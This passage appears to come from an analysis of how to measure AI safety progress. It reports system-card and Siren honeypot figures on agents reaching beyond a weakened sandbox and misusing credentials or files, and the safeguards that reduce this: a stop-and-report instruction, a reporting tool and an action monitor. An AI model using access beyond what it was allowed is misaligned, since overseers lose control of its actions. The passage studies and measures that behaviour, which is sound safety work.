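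Developers compare their own models more directly in system cards, which report a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has tested several Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an AI agent can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

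The fall from 39% is much too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the two newest models is negligible. Even with 1,700 scenarios, the standard error of that gap would be about 0.6 percentage points, three times the gap.

Anthropic later described a test of this kind, called Siren, in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). The test gave models routine tasks and placed something useful outside the sandbox. How much progress it shows depends on which behaviour one counts. Recent models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios, but they rarely misuse what they find. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), gives the rate of misuse as 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

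These figures are scores for whole models, not for individual techniques. Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models do better. It suspects that training examples and exercises about respecting boundaries helped, but the models also differ in ability and in how often they suspect they are being tested. A system card usually gives results for only two of the four combinations needed to distinguish the effect of the training from that of the model, the old model with its old training and the new model with its new training. To separate the causes, Anthropic would have to apply Mythos 5.2's safety training to the base version of Mythos 5, or the reverse.

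Models can also improve on some tests and get worse on others. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model's results on standard safety tests as mixed compared with Mythos 5. A dominance rule applied across tests instead of scales would not rank either model above the other.

Comparing models within one product line doesn't hold scale or ability fixed either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than earlier Sonnet models', and calls it the most capable Sonnet so far. The higher rating could mean that the safety training got worse, or that a more capable model was harder to make safe with the same training.

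Failure rates can also miss progress. Anthropic protects Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, with filters that block risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. In early tests, these filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than those on Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is equally strong. If so, the technique has improved by interfering with users less often, but all seven measures would show no change.

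The Siren study comes closer to measuring techniques, because it also tried several safeguards on the same models. One was a written instruction that described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. The instruction cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model, so the share of attempts that remained ranged from 4% to 32%, an eightfold difference.

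Anthropic then combined the instruction with a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on the agent's actions. Misuse fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. This is a large improvement over no safeguards, but rates this low make it hard to compare one successful combination with another. If a model shows no misuse in 1,700 scenarios, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.18%, so the test can't show whether the safeguards work better on those five models than on Mythos 5.
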